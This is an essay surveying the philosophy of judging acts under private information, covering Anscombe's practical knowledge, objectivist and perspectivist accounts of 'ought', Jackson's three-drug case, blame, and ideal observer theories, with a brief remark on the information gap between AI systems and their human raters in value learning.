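# Can observers judge conduct when only the agent knows the full situation?

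## What does the agent know that an observer does not?

An observer who judges an act usually knows different things from the agent who performed it. The agent knew certain facts, was aware of certain options and meant something by what she did. The observer has a record, a glimpse of the act or someone's account of it. Philosophers ask whether the rightness of an act depends on what the agent knew or on what some observer would think, and when a person who knows less may still conclude that the agent did wrong. Courts and psychologists face this difference in knowledge in practice, and more recently so do engineers who try to teach machines what people value.

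In an invented case, a patient on a hospital ward has a racing heart. The standard drug slows the heart but also lowers blood pressure. A second drug is slower and less reliable but doesn't affect blood pressure, so doctors on this ward keep it for patients whose pressure is already low. The chart shows a normal pressure from the afternoon. At two in the morning the doctor on duty measures it again, finds it dangerously low, and gives the second drug. She then runs to an alarm in another room and never writes the reading down. When her colleagues review the chart in the morning, it looks from what they can see as if she gave the wrong drug.

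### Four kinds of private information

The doctor's private information is whatever she knew when she acted that her colleagues do not know. The obvious example is the reading. It is a fact about the situation, and such facts are the easiest private information to share. She could have recorded the reading in one line of the chart, and she can still tell her colleagues about it, who then only have to decide whether they believe her.

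Her colleagues may also be wrong about her options. One of them thinks she should have telephoned the heart specialist, not knowing that she called twice and nobody answered. A chart records what a doctor did, but rarely what she tried to do or found she could not do, so choosing the least bad option can look like freely preferring the worse drug. The options she had may also differ from those she believed she had, and an observer may have to reconstruct both.

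The doctor also knows her own intention. Someone at the bedside would have seen a thumb press a plunger, and that movement would look the same whether she was treating a dangerous heart rhythm, keeping a patient quiet until her shift ended, or trying out a hunch. These are different acts, and observers who assume the wrong one will judge something she did not do.

Finally, the doctor knows how she deliberated. She may have considered the standard drug and rejected it because of the low reading, or she may have reached for the second drug out of habit and only afterwards seen that the reading supported it. She gives the same injection in both cases, with more or less the same intention to treat the patient, but most people would think differently of her in each.

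The agent's knowledge is also least reliable when it concerns their own deliberation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes an argument by the philosopher Gideon Rosen about two people who both fail to do what they had judged best. One still believes, while acting, that the other course is right. The other loses confidence in that judgment when the moment comes and talks himself out of it. Rosen thinks that blame depends largely on which of these happened, and that this is extremely hard to tell because people's minds are opaque to others and partly to themselves.

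The agent does not always know more than the observer. The same encyclopedia describes a pilot who begins take-off without realising that the gust lock, which holds the control surfaces still on a parked aircraft, is engaged. A mechanic on the tarmac might see the lock but cannot see that the pilot is unaware of it, and the mechanic would also need to know that to judge the pilot fairly.

### Knowing one's own act

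In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves. In her best-known example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells in its entry on action, a man moves his arm up and down to operate a pump. He is pumping poisoned water to a house in order to poison the people who live there. Each of these descriptions of what he is doing is true. Anscombe picks out the ones under which he acts intentionally by asking "Why?", a question that applies only if he recognises himself as doing the thing described. If he had no idea he was pumping water, he would not be pumping it intentionally. A second man who did not know about the poison could make the same movements and kill the same people without intentionally poisoning anyone, and an observer watching only their arms could not tell the two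 men apart.

The agent's understanding of what he is doing partly settles which intentional act it is. This is why Anscombe adopted Aquinas's phrase that practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands". Ordinary knowledge has to fit the facts, but with practical knowledge the action has to fit the agent's understanding, and a mismatch is a mistake in the performance. If the doctor means to draw up the second drug and picks up the wrong vial, her mistake is in what she does. On Anscombe's view, this also explains why the doctor need not watch herself to find out what she is doing. Similarly, I have to look at the blackboard to learn what you are writing on it, but not to learn what I am writing.

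Observers can still know what an agent is doing. Lam (2023), in *Dialectic Delicacies in Arguing for Agential Knowledge*, imagines Ellie climbing a tree to save a cat while a crowd looks on. The onlookers know that she is saving the cat by watching her, while Ellie knows it without watching herself. Lam points to the verb "notice". People notice that they are tapping a foot or have crossed their legs, but it would be odd to notice that one is rescuing a cat on purpose.

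Philosophers disagree about how people come by such knowledge. One popular answer is that the norms of practical reasoning can apply to a person only if she is able to know what she is doing, so she must be entitled to her beliefs about it. Lam objects that this explanation is backwards, because norms that presuppose an ability cannot be its source. Other philosophers deny that the knowledge has any special status. Some hold that people infer what they are doing, very fast, from what they know of their intentions. A more radical view is that people work out their own conduct by the same processes they use on everyone else, only with far more evidence. If that is right, the doctor's advantage over her colleagues is a matter of degree, though it could still be large.

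Shepherd and Carter (2023), in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, challenge a different assumption, that acting intentionally requires knowing that one is doing the thing at all. Their example is the baseball player Albert Pujols, who batted .359 in 2003, when the average major-league player batted .263. When Pujols gets a hit through years of practice and superb control, he surely gets it intentionally. But he does the same thing and fails nearly two times in three, so a mid-swing belief that he is getting a hit could very easily have been false. On a standard account, a belief counts as knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. On that account, Pujols can get a hit intentionally without knowing, as he swings, that he is getting one.

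One reply is that Pujols knows that a hit is likely enough. Shepherd and Carter answer with the example of Ticha, a basketball player who makes half her shots from a certain spot but pessimistically believes she makes only a quarter. When she scores, she does so intentionally, even though her estimate of the odds was false.

I think the objection succeeds against the claim that agents always know what they are intentionally doing under every description, but it does less to undermine the part of that claim that matters for observers. Pujols may not know that he is getting a hit, but he knows that he is swinging and trying for one. Donald Davidson, usually seen as Anscombe's main opponent, kept a similar requirement that the agent know what she is doing under at least one description that makes the act intentional. The doctor knows that she is giving the second drug in order to slow the heart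 without lowering the pressure. She learns whether she is in fact slowing it from the monitor, like anyone else in the room.

Li (2026), in *The Role of Observation in Practical Knowledge*, would give observation a role even earlier. Anscombe accepted that sight helps a person write neatly but considered it only an aid, since one can write with closed eyes. Li replies that someone writing this way still relies on the feel of pen and paper, and concludes that perception, of the active kind involved in handling things, is part of the agent's knowledge. If Li is also right, the doctor has the most authority about what she was aiming at, and less as the description includes more of what happened in the world, which her colleagues can observe for themselves.

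### Wrong, to blame, and who may say so

When the colleagues say that she "did wrong", they may mean that the act was wrong, that she is to blame for it, or that they are entitled to tell her so. People shift between these judgments without noticing, and private information affects each one differently.

Isserow (2024), in *Situational Dependence and Blame's Arrow*, separates the act from the blame by way of excuses. A woman is walking her dog when her boss rings and threatens to sack her. She has a mild panic attack, and she leaves the dog's mess on a neighbour's lawn. Leaving it there was wrong. The panic makes her less blameworthy, perhaps much less, because she had lost some of her control. An excuse of this kind presupposes that there was a wrong to excuse, and it comes in degrees. A justification removes the wrong itself. (Isserow notes that this way of drawing the line is common but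 not the only one.)

If the low reading counts for anything, it justifies what she did, and there is nothing to forgive. Kindly colleagues who hear about it are likely to mistake it for an excuse and say that nobody could blame her. Objectivists and perspectivists disagree about whether she is justified because the pressure really was low or because she had good grounds for thinking so. Objectivists let all the facts decide what an agent ought to do, while perspectivists go by the agent's own beliefs or evidence. Suppose instead that the pressure was normal and she misread the gauge at the end of a very long shift. For an objectivist, she gave the wrong drug but has an excuse. She may not have even that if the misreading traces back to something she is to blame for, such as using a gauge she knew to be faulty. Isserow's example of such tracing is a driver who puts on lipstick at the wheel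 and so fails to see a child in the road.

Whether it was wrong not to write down the reading is a separate question. The alarm in the other room is relevant to that question, but not to the choice of drug.

Before blaming someone, an observer may need to find out what that person was aware of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who breaks Mary's arm by pressing a wall button that starts the treadmill she is standing on. To be blameworthy, he might need to have been aware of what he was doing, its moral significance, its likely consequences and the alternatives to it, though philosophers dispute each of these requirements. If John thought the button was a light switch, he did something wrong but may well be blameless, provided that his ignorance was not his own fault.

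An agent can also be blameworthy without having done wrong. Some philosophers, including Ishtiyaque Haji and Michael Zimmerman, hold that blame depends on whether the agent believed she was doing wrong. For example, a spiteful doctor might give the second drug without measuring the pressure, because she believes it is normal and expects the drug to leave the patient worse off. By luck the pressure is low and the patient recovers. If someone else had recorded the pressure, her colleagues would congratulate her. On Haji's and Zimmerman's view she is blameworthy, even though her act was right by the objectivist's standard. Her colleagues could have measured the pressure with a gauge, but they had no way to measure what she believed about it.

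To be entitled to say so, an observer must meet two further conditions, one of which is having enough evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on blame notes that philosophers' imaginary cases always have an omniscient narrator, while real life has none. Readers of the doctor's story know about the reading because the story includes it, but her colleagues need evidence for their opinion. The entry holds that blame must meet some standard of evidence even when its target is blameworthy. How high that standard should be is debatable. In *The Knowledge Norm of Blaming*, Kelp argues that blame requires knowledge, by analogy with assertion. Many philosophers think that nobody should assert outright that a lottery ticket has lost merely because it was unlikely to win. Similarly, on Kelp's view, the doctor's colleagues shouldn't blame her merely because most departures from the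 standard drug turn out to be mistakes, even if the accusation happens to be true.

The remaining condition is that the accuser has standing to criticize. Observers can lack it because the matter is none of their business or because they do the same thing themselves. A colleague who leaves half of his own readings off the chart is badly placed to complain about her omission, however good his evidence. But his hypocrisy does not make her omission any less wrong, so "who are you to talk?" does not answer the charge.

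### Finding rightness and making it

Philosophers have given observers two roles. In the first, an observer detects whether an act is right, as a proofreader finds misspellings that were already on the page and can miss some. In the second, the observer's approval makes the act right, as the judges of a literary prize make somebody the winner by voting. Any rule that gives an observer the second role is an observer-based criterion, whether the observer is actual or idealised.

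If the doctor's colleagues are trying to detect whether her prescription was right, it was already right or wrong at two in the morning, and by eight they have misjudged it because they lack the reading. If their approval is what makes the prescription right, they cannot be mistaken in that way. But then the prescription is wrong while they have only the chart and becomes right when she tells them about the gauge, although nothing about the patient, the drug or her reasons has changed. That is hard to accept, so a defender of the criterion will probably want a better-informed observer, and must then specify how much of the agent's private information that observer should have.

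In ordinary talk, it is easy to confuse evidence that conduct was wrong with a definition of wrong conduct. The remark "No competent doctor would approve of this" can be offered as either. It is good evidence that a prescription was wrong when the competent doctors know what the prescriber knew, but someone can accept it as evidence without agreeing that the doctors' disapproval is what makes the prescription wrong.

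### When one of the parties is a machine

Value learning, the attempt to infer what people value from data about their judgments or conduct, also involves an agent and an observer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare what a system has done, and training makes the behaviour they prefer more likely. The system is the better-informed agent and the people are the observers. For example, a coding system may have run two hundred commands, while the person rating it sees only a short summary and a program that appears to work. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the positions are reversed. The system observes people's choices and infers which goals would explain them, so the people have private information that the system lacks. A system that learned from this ward's records would find a doctor giving the second drug to a patient with normal blood pressure,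 and would have to explain that choice from the records alone.

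## Does right action depend on what the agent knows, on all the facts, or on what the observer knows?

The doctor on the ward correctly measured a low blood pressure, so her knowledge and the facts both favoured the second drug. We therefore cannot tell from her example which of them made the injection right. Kiesewetter (2011), in *“Ought” and the Perspective of the Agent*, uses a case in which the doctor's evidence and the facts favour different treatments. Her patient will die unless she treats him soon, and she has two treatments to choose from. After careful study she concludes that treatment A will cure him and treatment B will kill him, but the evidence has misled her and B is the cure. Which treatment ought she to give?

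Objectivists, who count all the facts, including those nobody knows, answer B. G. E. Moore defended this view in 1912, and later defenders include Judith Jarvis Thomson and Peter Graham. Perspectivists answer A. Some, such as H. A. Prichard and W. D. Ross in the 1930s, go by the agent's beliefs. Others, including Michael Zimmerman and Kiesewetter himself, go by the evidence available to her, which for Kiesewetter is roughly the facts she would take into account if she reasoned properly.

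Beliefs and evidence usually agree, but MacFarlane (2016), in *Replies to Egan, Schroeder, and Harman*, gives two examples in which they don't. In the first, a man ignores plenty of evidence that live rattlesnakes are dangerous, convinces himself that they are safe, and picks them up. Going by his beliefs, he is doing what he ought to do. In the second, a woman believes, against overwhelming evidence, that a vial of medicine contains poison, and she does what she ought to do going by the evidence when she gives it to a sick person to kill them. Kiesewetter prefers evidence because of cases like the first, since people could otherwise escape a duty by refusing to believe an inconvenient truth. The choice also matters to observers, who can often find out what evidence a person had more easily than what she concluded from it.

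Many philosophers prefer to judge acts by both the facts and the agent's view of them. Holly Smith, in *Subjective Rightness*, traces this position to Bertrand Russell, C. D. Broad, Prichard and Ross, who noticed that some acts seem both right and wrong. In one of her examples, Tom is a security guard in a skyscraper that an aeroplane has hit. He expects the lifts to fail, so he sends the office workers down the stairs. They all die because the stairs take too long, but the lifts keep running long enough to have saved them. Joan, another guard, has a grudge against her ex-husband and directs everyone at his firm to lifts that she expects to fail. They all reach safety. In the usual terminology, Tom's act is objectively wrong but subjectively right, and Joan's is the reverse. The distinction also applies for people who don't judge acts by their consequences, since a judge who accepts the rule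 "never convict the innocent" can be mistaken about who is innocent.

However, Tom still has to send the workers one way or the other. Kiesewetter and Fox (2019), in *Revisiting the Argument from Action Guidance*, both point out that a person who asks "What ought I to do?" needs a single answer. Even if she knows that an act is subjectively right and objectively wrong, she still has to decide whether to do it. If she then asks what she ought to do all things considered, dividing that phrase into two senses again leaves her without a single answer. Nor does distinguishing the two senses settle the dispute between objectivists and perspectivists, who disagree about the "ought" that ends deliberation.

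### Jill and the three drugs

Frank Jackson published the best-known example in 1991. Jill is a physician whose patient, John, has a skin complaint that is minor but not trivial. Drug A is very likely to relieve it without completely curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure John completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

Suppose a complete cure is worth 100, partial relief 90 and death −1,000, and drug A is certain to bring partial relief.

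| Drug | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected value at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| B | 100 | −1,000 | −450 |
| C | −1,000 | 100 | −450 |

The −450 is half of 100 plus half of −1,000. Almost everyone agrees that the only responsible choice for Jill is to give A. C would be the better bet only if she were more than about 99.1 per cent sure that it was the cure.

Objectivists cannot say that she ought to give A. Given all the facts, she ought to give whichever of B and C is the cure, and although she doesn't know which one it is, she knows it isn't A. Moore thought that ignorance did little harm here, because a person may be justified in saying that she ought to do something if it is probably the best thing to do. Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010) point out in *Ifs and Oughts* that this doesn't help someone who is certain that the sensible option is not the best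 one. They also doubt Moore's advice in ordinary cases. A driver at a blind crossing on a country road may be nearly certain that no car is coming, and therefore that speeding through would turn out best, but still not be justified in saying that he ought to speed through.

They take their diagnosis from Allan Gibbard. The objective "ought" only ranks outcomes from best to worst, while a sensible decision also depends on how far apart they are. Suppose, in Jill's case, that the bad drug would leave John at 85, slightly worse off than drug A would, instead of killing him. The cure still ranks first, drug A second and the bad drug last. But B and C now have an expected value of 92.5 each, so Jill should take the gamble.

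Kiesewetter argues that objectivism would misguide Jill. He relies on a principle many philosophers accept, that it is irrational to believe you ought to do something without intending to do it. If Jill is an objectivist, she believes she ought not to give A, because giving it would mean not giving the cure. If she is also rational, she intends not to give it. That leaves her with B and C, and an even chance of killing a man who has a skin complaint. The same objection applies to a weaker view that Thomson adopted in 2008, on which "ought" depends only on facts available to some human being, as long as Jill knows that someone can tell B from C.

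### Wrong without being to blame

Objectivists usually reply that giving A is wrong but blameless, while giving B or C would be blameworthy even if it happened to cure John.

This does not account for Smith's third guard, Pete, who thinks the lifts have an 80 per cent chance of failing and the stairs have a 50 per cent chance of being too slow. He sends people down the stairs, and they die. Tom is blameless because he believed he was doing the right thing, but Pete believed only that the stairs were the better bet. To explain why Pete is also blameless, one has to appeal to the fact that the stairs were the better bet, which he could use in choosing. Jill's case is even more awkward, because she is sure that A is not the best drug.

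If some wrongs were worse than others, an objectivist could give Jill a basis for choosing. Giving A falls short of the best outcome by 10, while giving B or C has an even chance of falling short by nothing or by 1,100, an average of 550. A conscientious person who cannot be sure of avoiding wrong would prefer a small, certain wrong to an even chance of a terrible one. According to Fox, Graham holds that an objectivist theory can guide a conscientious person who is ignorant of the facts.

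On this reply, Jill gives the right drug but knowingly does what she believes she ought not to do. Krister Bykvist defends objectivism in *How to Do Wrong Knowingly and Get Away with It*. The reply fails if a rational person who concludes "I ought not to do this" must not intend to do it. But if she can reach that conclusion and sensibly go ahead because every alternative is riskier, Jackson's case is a much weaker objection to objectivism.

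Fox tries to assume less about the guidance a theory must give. He starts only from the assumption that people can sometimes follow a moral theory correctly, and argues that they never could if objectivism were true. His argument also needs the assumption that anyone who is an objectivist about action must be an objectivist about belief. Otherwise, he says, the doctor with the misleading evidence ought to believe that she ought to give A, since her evidence supports it, yet ought not to intend to give it. An objectivist who has already accepted that Jill may knowingly do wrong might accept this uncomfortable combination too.

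### Advice from someone who knows more

Perspectivists also have difficulty explaining advice. Suppose that a colleague who knows that C is the cure tells Jill, "You ought to give C." This seems to be the only good advice he could give. But on the evidence Jill has when he speaks, C is worth −450 and A is worth 90, so if "ought" depends on her evidence, he seems to have said something false. Thomson, whom Kolodny and MacFarlane quote, thought that an adviser should look beyond the beliefs of the person asking, and took it to be "incumbent on me to find out what is the case".

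Prichard and Ross answered that the advice becomes true by changing Jill's evidence, much as one might say "You want to go left at the light" to a driver who doesn't yet want to. Kiesewetter thinks this concedes too much, because the advice would still be strictly false when the colleague gave it. He also rejects the idea that advisers have their own sense of "ought". If Jill has just concluded that she ought to give A, her colleague can say "No, you ought to give C", and she can admit that she was wrong. If they meant different things by "ought", he would not be contradicting her, and she would have no mistake to admit.

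Kolodny and MacFarlane add that two senses would not be enough. In their main example, which has the same structure as Jackson's, floodwater threatens ten miners who are all in one of two shafts, A or B. The person in charge doesn't know which shaft they are in, and the sandbags will block only one. As far as she knows, blocking the right shaft will save all ten, blocking the wrong one will drown all ten, and blocking neither will drown one, so she decides to block neither. Then an adviser arrives who doesn't know where the miners are either but understands how the water will flow. He can see that if she leaves both shafts open, a clay wall will collapse, seal off A and send the flood into B. If she blocks A, the sandbags will eventually give way, the water will divide and one miner will drown. If she blocks B, all the water will go into A.

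The adviser tells the agent that she ought to block A. That isn't the best option on her evidence. Nor is it the best on all the facts, since it cannot save all ten. So his "ought" is neither subjective nor objective in the usual senses, and similar cases would require more senses. Jackson called this an "annoying profusion". The example is also a problem for objectivists, who often cite advice as support for their view, because this adviser recommends something that he knows is not objectively best.

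Kiesewetter's own solution is that if Jill has to act at noon, what she ought to do depends on the evidence available to her at noon, not on the evidence she has when somebody makes the judgment. Her colleague speaks at ten to twelve, and what he says is already true then, because by noon she will know from him that C is the cure. Kiesewetter thinks this also fits how people talk about themselves. If Jill knew that other people in the room could tell B from C, she wouldn't confidently say that she ought to give A. She would say that she didn't know what she ought to do.

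Kolodny and MacFarlane object that a colleague who cannot get his message across to Jill will still believe that she ought to give C. Kiesewetter thinks that what she ought to do depends on why the message fails. If the colleague is out of earshot, Jill ought to give A, and he should agree on reflection, however much he regrets it. If she can hear him but has good reason to distrust him, she also ought to give A, because acting on his word would be too risky. If she distrusts him for no good reason, she ought to give C, because his word is evidence and she is failing to use it.

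The hardest case for Kiesewetter is a colleague who knows the answer and keeps quiet. Kiesewetter accepts that this colleague could truly say "You ought to give A", though the remark would be misleading because it suggests that the colleague has nothing better to offer. It is odd that the colleague can make the remark true just by withholding what he knows. Kiesewetter can reply that the colleague ought to speak up, which explains much of the oddity, though perhaps not all of it.

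If what Jill ought to do depended on whatever evidence she happened to have at noon, reading medical journals the night before would not help her find out what she ought to do, and she might as well destroy the evidence she had. Kiesewetter therefore amends his rule so that what she ought to do depends on the evidence she would have at noon if from now on she looked for evidence as she ought to. She need not find everything she could have found. If her evidence gives her reason to search the library, but only a former colleague whom she has no reason to telephone knows the answer, she still ought to give A. An observer therefore has to consider what Jill should have looked up as well as what she knew.

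Jill could have reached a true conclusion without her well-informed colleague, so we still need to explain why his advice helps her. Kiesewetter borrows his explanation from Björnsson and Finlay's *Metaethical Contextualism Defended* (2010). People who deliberate care about more than getting their "ought" judgments right, and Jill cares about John's health. Before her colleague spoke, the best she could expect for John was an outcome worth 90, and now it is one worth 100.

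### Letting the assessor's information decide

Kolodny and MacFarlane draw a more radical conclusion, called assessor relativism, from conversations like this one. They think that Jill and her colleague are discussing a single claim, that she ought to give A, and that its truth depends on the information of whoever assesses it. The claim is true relative to what Jill knew before he came in, but false relative to what he knows.

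MacFarlane and Kolodny's *What You Ought to Believe* uses the example of a tossed coin. One person has peeked and seen heads, and the other hasn't looked. The one who hasn't looked says she ought not to believe it landed heads and ought not to believe it landed tails. The one who peeked replies, "No, you ought to believe that it landed heads." The first speaker made no mistake in her reasoning, but she now has to take back what she said. MacFarlane and Kolodny think only a relativist account explains this. On that account, she must retract a claim if it is false by the information she has now, even if it was true by the information she had when she made it.

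Kolodny and MacFarlane's view of "ought" is part of a larger argument about logic, which Jackson's case can illustrate. If B is the cure, Jill ought to give B, and if C is the cure, she ought to give C. One of them is the cure. So it seems to follow that she ought to give B or ought to give C, although she ought to give A. They avoid this conclusion by denying that modus ponens, the inference from "if P, then Q" and "P" to "Q", is always valid. On their account, "if C is the cure" adds that supposition to the information used to judge what Jill ought to do. Without the supposition, C may no longer be the drug she ought to give. The proposal is still under discussion. *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (Caso, 2026) starts from their two requirements for any theory of words like "ought", that it make them relative to information and that modus ponens fail for them.

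Björnsson and Finlay defend a less radical theory, contextualism. They think that an "ought" sentence is incomplete until the context in which it is uttered supplies a body of information. When the person in charge at the mine says that she ought to block neither shaft, she may mean that this is best given the information she can expect to have in time. If a physicist unexpectedly arrives, knowing that the miners are in shaft A, and says that she ought to block A, the physicist means that this is best given the new information. The two claims are then compatible, so contextualists have to explain why the physicist would begin with "No".

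Björnsson and Finlay suggest that she is rejecting the decision and may not be contradicting the original claim. Ordinary replies often work this way. If someone says "I was told that Sally stole the money", a natural answer is "Yes, that's true, she did", which confirms that Sally stole the money, not that the speaker was told so. *Disagreeing about 'Ought'* (2014), a reply in the journal *Ethics*, argues that Björnsson and Finlay can explain how advice helps people deliberate but not how people use "ought" when they report disagreements.

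They also give an example that seems to count against relativism. The person in charge blocks neither shaft, and nine miners survive. At the debriefing, everyone knows that all ten miners were in shaft A and that blocking it would have saved them all. It is still natural to say that she ought to have blocked neither shaft. That remark would be false if its truth depended on everything the speakers now know.

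### An observer who knows less

The examples so far mostly concern advisers and critics who know more than the agent. Now suppose that Jill has tested the drugs and knows that C is the cure. A nurse who knows everything about the case except that there was a test watches her give C. Given what he knows, A was worth 90 and C was worth −450. He concludes that she ought to have given A and that she took an appalling risk with John's life.

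Kiesewetter would say that the nurse is mistaken, since the test was part of the evidence available to Jill when she acted. An objectivist would agree, because C was in fact the cure. But a relativist who always used the assessor's information would have to say that the nurse's verdict was true as he assessed it. If his information settled what Jill ought to do, she would have to ignore her own test because somebody who hadn't seen it was watching. If another doctor who had seen the result was also watching, the two observers' information would require Jill to give different drugs.

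Björnsson and Finlay raise a similar difficulty. Their observer is watching the mine on closed-circuit television. She knows that the physicist has just told the person in charge where the miners are, but she couldn't hear the location. Given what the observer knows, blocking neither shaft would be best. Yet she could reasonably think that the person in charge would be wrong to conclude from the conversation that neither shaft should be blocked. People generally defer to those who know more, unless they suspect them of using the knowledge badly.

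Relativists don't have to accept the nurse's verdict, because they don't have to use his information. As Björnsson and Finlay report, Kolodny and MacFarlane allow an assessor to judge by somebody else's information. In *What You Ought to Believe*, MacFarlane and Kolodny say that when an assessor is only appraising someone, not advising them, the relevant information is what that person had at the time. For example, ancient schoolchildren believed that the Earth was flat because everything they had learned supported it. A modern critic knows better, but can still say that they believed what they ought to have believed. In later replies, MacFarlane also allows speakers to tie "ought" explicitly to what a named person knows.

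The same rule applies to the critic of the schoolchildren, who knows more than they did, and to the nurse, who knows less than Jill. If the nurse is appraising what Jill did, he should go by what she knew, and by that standard she ought to have given C.

It is less clear what relativists should say if the nurse speaks up before the injection. He is then giving advice, so the exception for appraisal doesn't cover him, and relative to his information it is true that Jill ought to give A. Björnsson and Finlay observe that people don't generally think it appropriate to advise those who know more than they do. Relativists can at least explain why the nurse has to retract his advice if Jill says that she has tested the drugs and he believes her. They can also explain why she has nothing to retract, since his not having seen the test is no evidence about the drugs.

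Because their theory allows this flexibility, relativists have to explain why an assessor uses his own information on one occasion and the agent's on another, and their explanation will refer to his purposes. Contextualists already explain the same examples by referring to speakers' purposes. Björnsson and Finlay conclude that the two theories may have reached a stalemate and might even differ only in terminology. The nurse is in much the same position under either theory. He may judge by Jill's information, but he cannot learn from the theory what that information was. If he doesn't know that she ran a test, he can sincerely try to judge by what she knew and still reach the wrong verdict.

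The observer would do better if he knew that there had been a test, even without knowing the result, because he could then think that Jill ought to give whichever drug the test had identified. If the test is completely reliable, following it has a value of 100 given what he knows. He can judge this without knowing everything Jill knows, as long as he knows that she has the answer and has good grounds for trusting it.

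But the observer does need to know how accurate the test was. If it had been right 95 per cent of the time, C would have been worth 95 minus 50, or 45, and Jill ought still to have given A on her evidence. Suppose that she gave C after a test like that and John recovered. Objectivists would say that she acted as she ought to have, and evidence-relative perspectivists would disagree. An observer who heard only that she had tested the drugs and cured the patient couldn't tell which of these situations he was judging.

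A less informed observer may also know something relevant that the agent doesn't. Suppose that the nurse saw someone swap the labels on B and C after Jill's test, but still doesn't know what the test showed. Jill ought to give A based on what he knows alone, and the bottle labelled C based on what she knows alone. Based on their combined information, she ought to give the bottle labelled B. On Kiesewetter's view, what she ought to do depends on whether the nurse can tell her about the swap before she gives the injection.

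### What difference Jill's knowledge makes

For an objectivist, Jill's knowledge is only evidence that giving C was right. The injection was right because C was the cure, and it would have been just as right if she had chosen C over B by tossing a coin. The nurse could find out whether it was right by testing the drugs himself, without asking her. But objectivists can't ignore knowledge altogether. Kiesewetter notes that if ignorance never affected what people ought to do, it would seem that nobody ever ought to learn anything.

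For an evidence-relative perspectivist, the test result is part of what made the injection right. Without it, giving John drug C would have been wrong even if he had recovered. The nurse could learn which drug was the cure by testing them himself, but he would also have to find out whether Jill had that evidence when she acted. A laboratory record might show this. If rightness depends on her beliefs, he would also need to know what she made of the result, which a laboratory record cannot show.

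People who distinguish several senses of "ought" can accept both accounts, so the nurse would have to say which kind of rightness he was asking about. For an assessor relativist, Jill's test matters if the nurse judges by her information but not if he judges by his own. Even if he judges by his own information, his approval would not make her act right. He could disapprove of an act that was best by that information, and he would be wrong.

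## Can an ideally informed observer define what is right?

The nurse's disapproval didn't make Jill's injection wrong, because he had never heard of her test. It would be harder to dismiss the disapproval of someone who knew about the test and everything else that mattered, and who had no reason to take sides. Some philosophers call such a person an ideal observer and have proposed that this observer's approval makes an act right.

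The idea goes back to the Scottish philosopher and economist Adam Smith. In a late edition of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, he discusses Jean Calas, a merchant whom a court in Toulouse put to death in 1762 for murdering his own son. Calas was innocent but could not convince his judges. Smith thought that a person who is wrongly condemned can still appeal to an imagined spectator who is impartial and well informed.

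In *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Ben-Moshe reconstructs how Smith arrives at this spectator. When we watch somebody act, we imagine being in his situation and approve if what we feel there matches what he feels. But the people who watch us may have the facts wrong or have something to gain, and we want to deserve their praise as well as receive it. So we learn to imagine a bystander who knows the facts and has no connection with anyone involved, and to ask what he would feel. We form our idea of this bystander gradually, over a lifetime of judging other people and learning what they think of us.

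The impartial spectator Calas imagines knows what Calas did because Calas knows it. The judges could also have imagined an impartial spectator, but they would have given him the same false evidence that misled them. Imagining a spectator helps people correct for self-interest much more than for ignorance. Smith admits that even an innocent man may begin to doubt himself when everyone condemns him, and that his last appeal is then to God, who knows what he did.

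A whole society can also share a bias. Smith's example is infanticide in ancient Greece, which long custom had made respectable. Smith does not make clear whether each society has its own impartial spectator or there is one for everybody. Ben-Moshe suggests that people begin with a spectator who applies their society's standards fairly, and that this spectator's sympathies widen as people learn about those whom the standards leave out. His example is John Newton, who captained slave ships and later campaigned against the slave trade. In 1788 Newton answered those who dismissed Africans as savages by saying that he had lived among Africans for a long time and had often slept safely in their towns, in a house full of goods with only a mat for a door.

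### Firth's definition and Brandt's defence

In 1952 the American philosopher Roderick Firth used the spectator to define what is right. On his theory, to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. The theory does not require such an observer to exist.

Firth's observer knows every non-ethical fact, which on the hospital ward would include the blood pressure, the two unanswered calls and what the doctor meant to do. Firth leaves out ethical facts because a definition of "right" would be circular if it relied on someone who already knew what was right. The observer is also "omnipercipient", able to imagine all these facts as vividly as if they were present, including how frightened the patient was. The observer is disinterested, with nothing to gain or lose, and dispassionate, with no love or grudge towards anyone in particular.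 The observer is also consistent, and so would not approve of an act on Monday and condemn an exact copy of it on Tuesday. In every other respect the observer is a normal human being, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the description, and Firth himself said that any plausible account of an ideal observer would be "a partial description of God".

Philosophers have disputed most of these traits. Rankin (2010), in *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory*, argues that the observer should be passionate, because passion motivates people to act and keeps ethical decisions within human reach. Ben-Moshe thinks Firth's observer is so unlike us that it is unclear why its decisions should bind us, and prefers Smith's spectator, whom people can construct from their own experience.

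Firth's theory has an advantage over views on which "right" means something different for each speaker. If two people disagree about whether an act is right, both are making claims about how the same kind of observer would react, so at most one of them is correct. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends the theory by arguing that it can explain such disagreements.

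Richard Brandt, another American philosopher, required less of the observer than Firth did. In 1959 he suggested that one thing is better than another if it would be preferred by anyone who was impartial, calm, otherwise normal, and fully and vividly informed about both. Ben-Moshe notes that Brandt wanted a standard for correct moral judgments, whereas Firth mainly wanted to analyse what moral words mean. By 1963 Brandt was openly arguing that philosophers shouldn't base their moral conclusions on the meaning of ordinary moral words.

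In the lecture *Moral Philosophy and the Analysis of Language*, Brandt (1963) calls an attitude rational for a person if he would adopt it in a normal frame of mind, with all the relevant knowledge vividly before him and no mistakes in his logic. One argument for this standard is that it makes the fullest possible use of facts and logic in choosing. Another is that it settles doubts about whether it is reasonable to do one's duty when duty requires a sacrifice. Brandt thinks that once a person knows what he would choose with all the facts vividly in mind, he can no longer question whether that choice is reasonable.

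One objection is that fully informed people might still want quite different things. Brandt replies that many attitudes that are logically possible may be psychologically impossible for a normal person who knows the facts. For example, he thinks nobody would prefer a smaller good to a larger one merely because it came sooner, if he vividly understood that he himself would enjoy both. Brandt admits that psychologists had not yet established many such limits.

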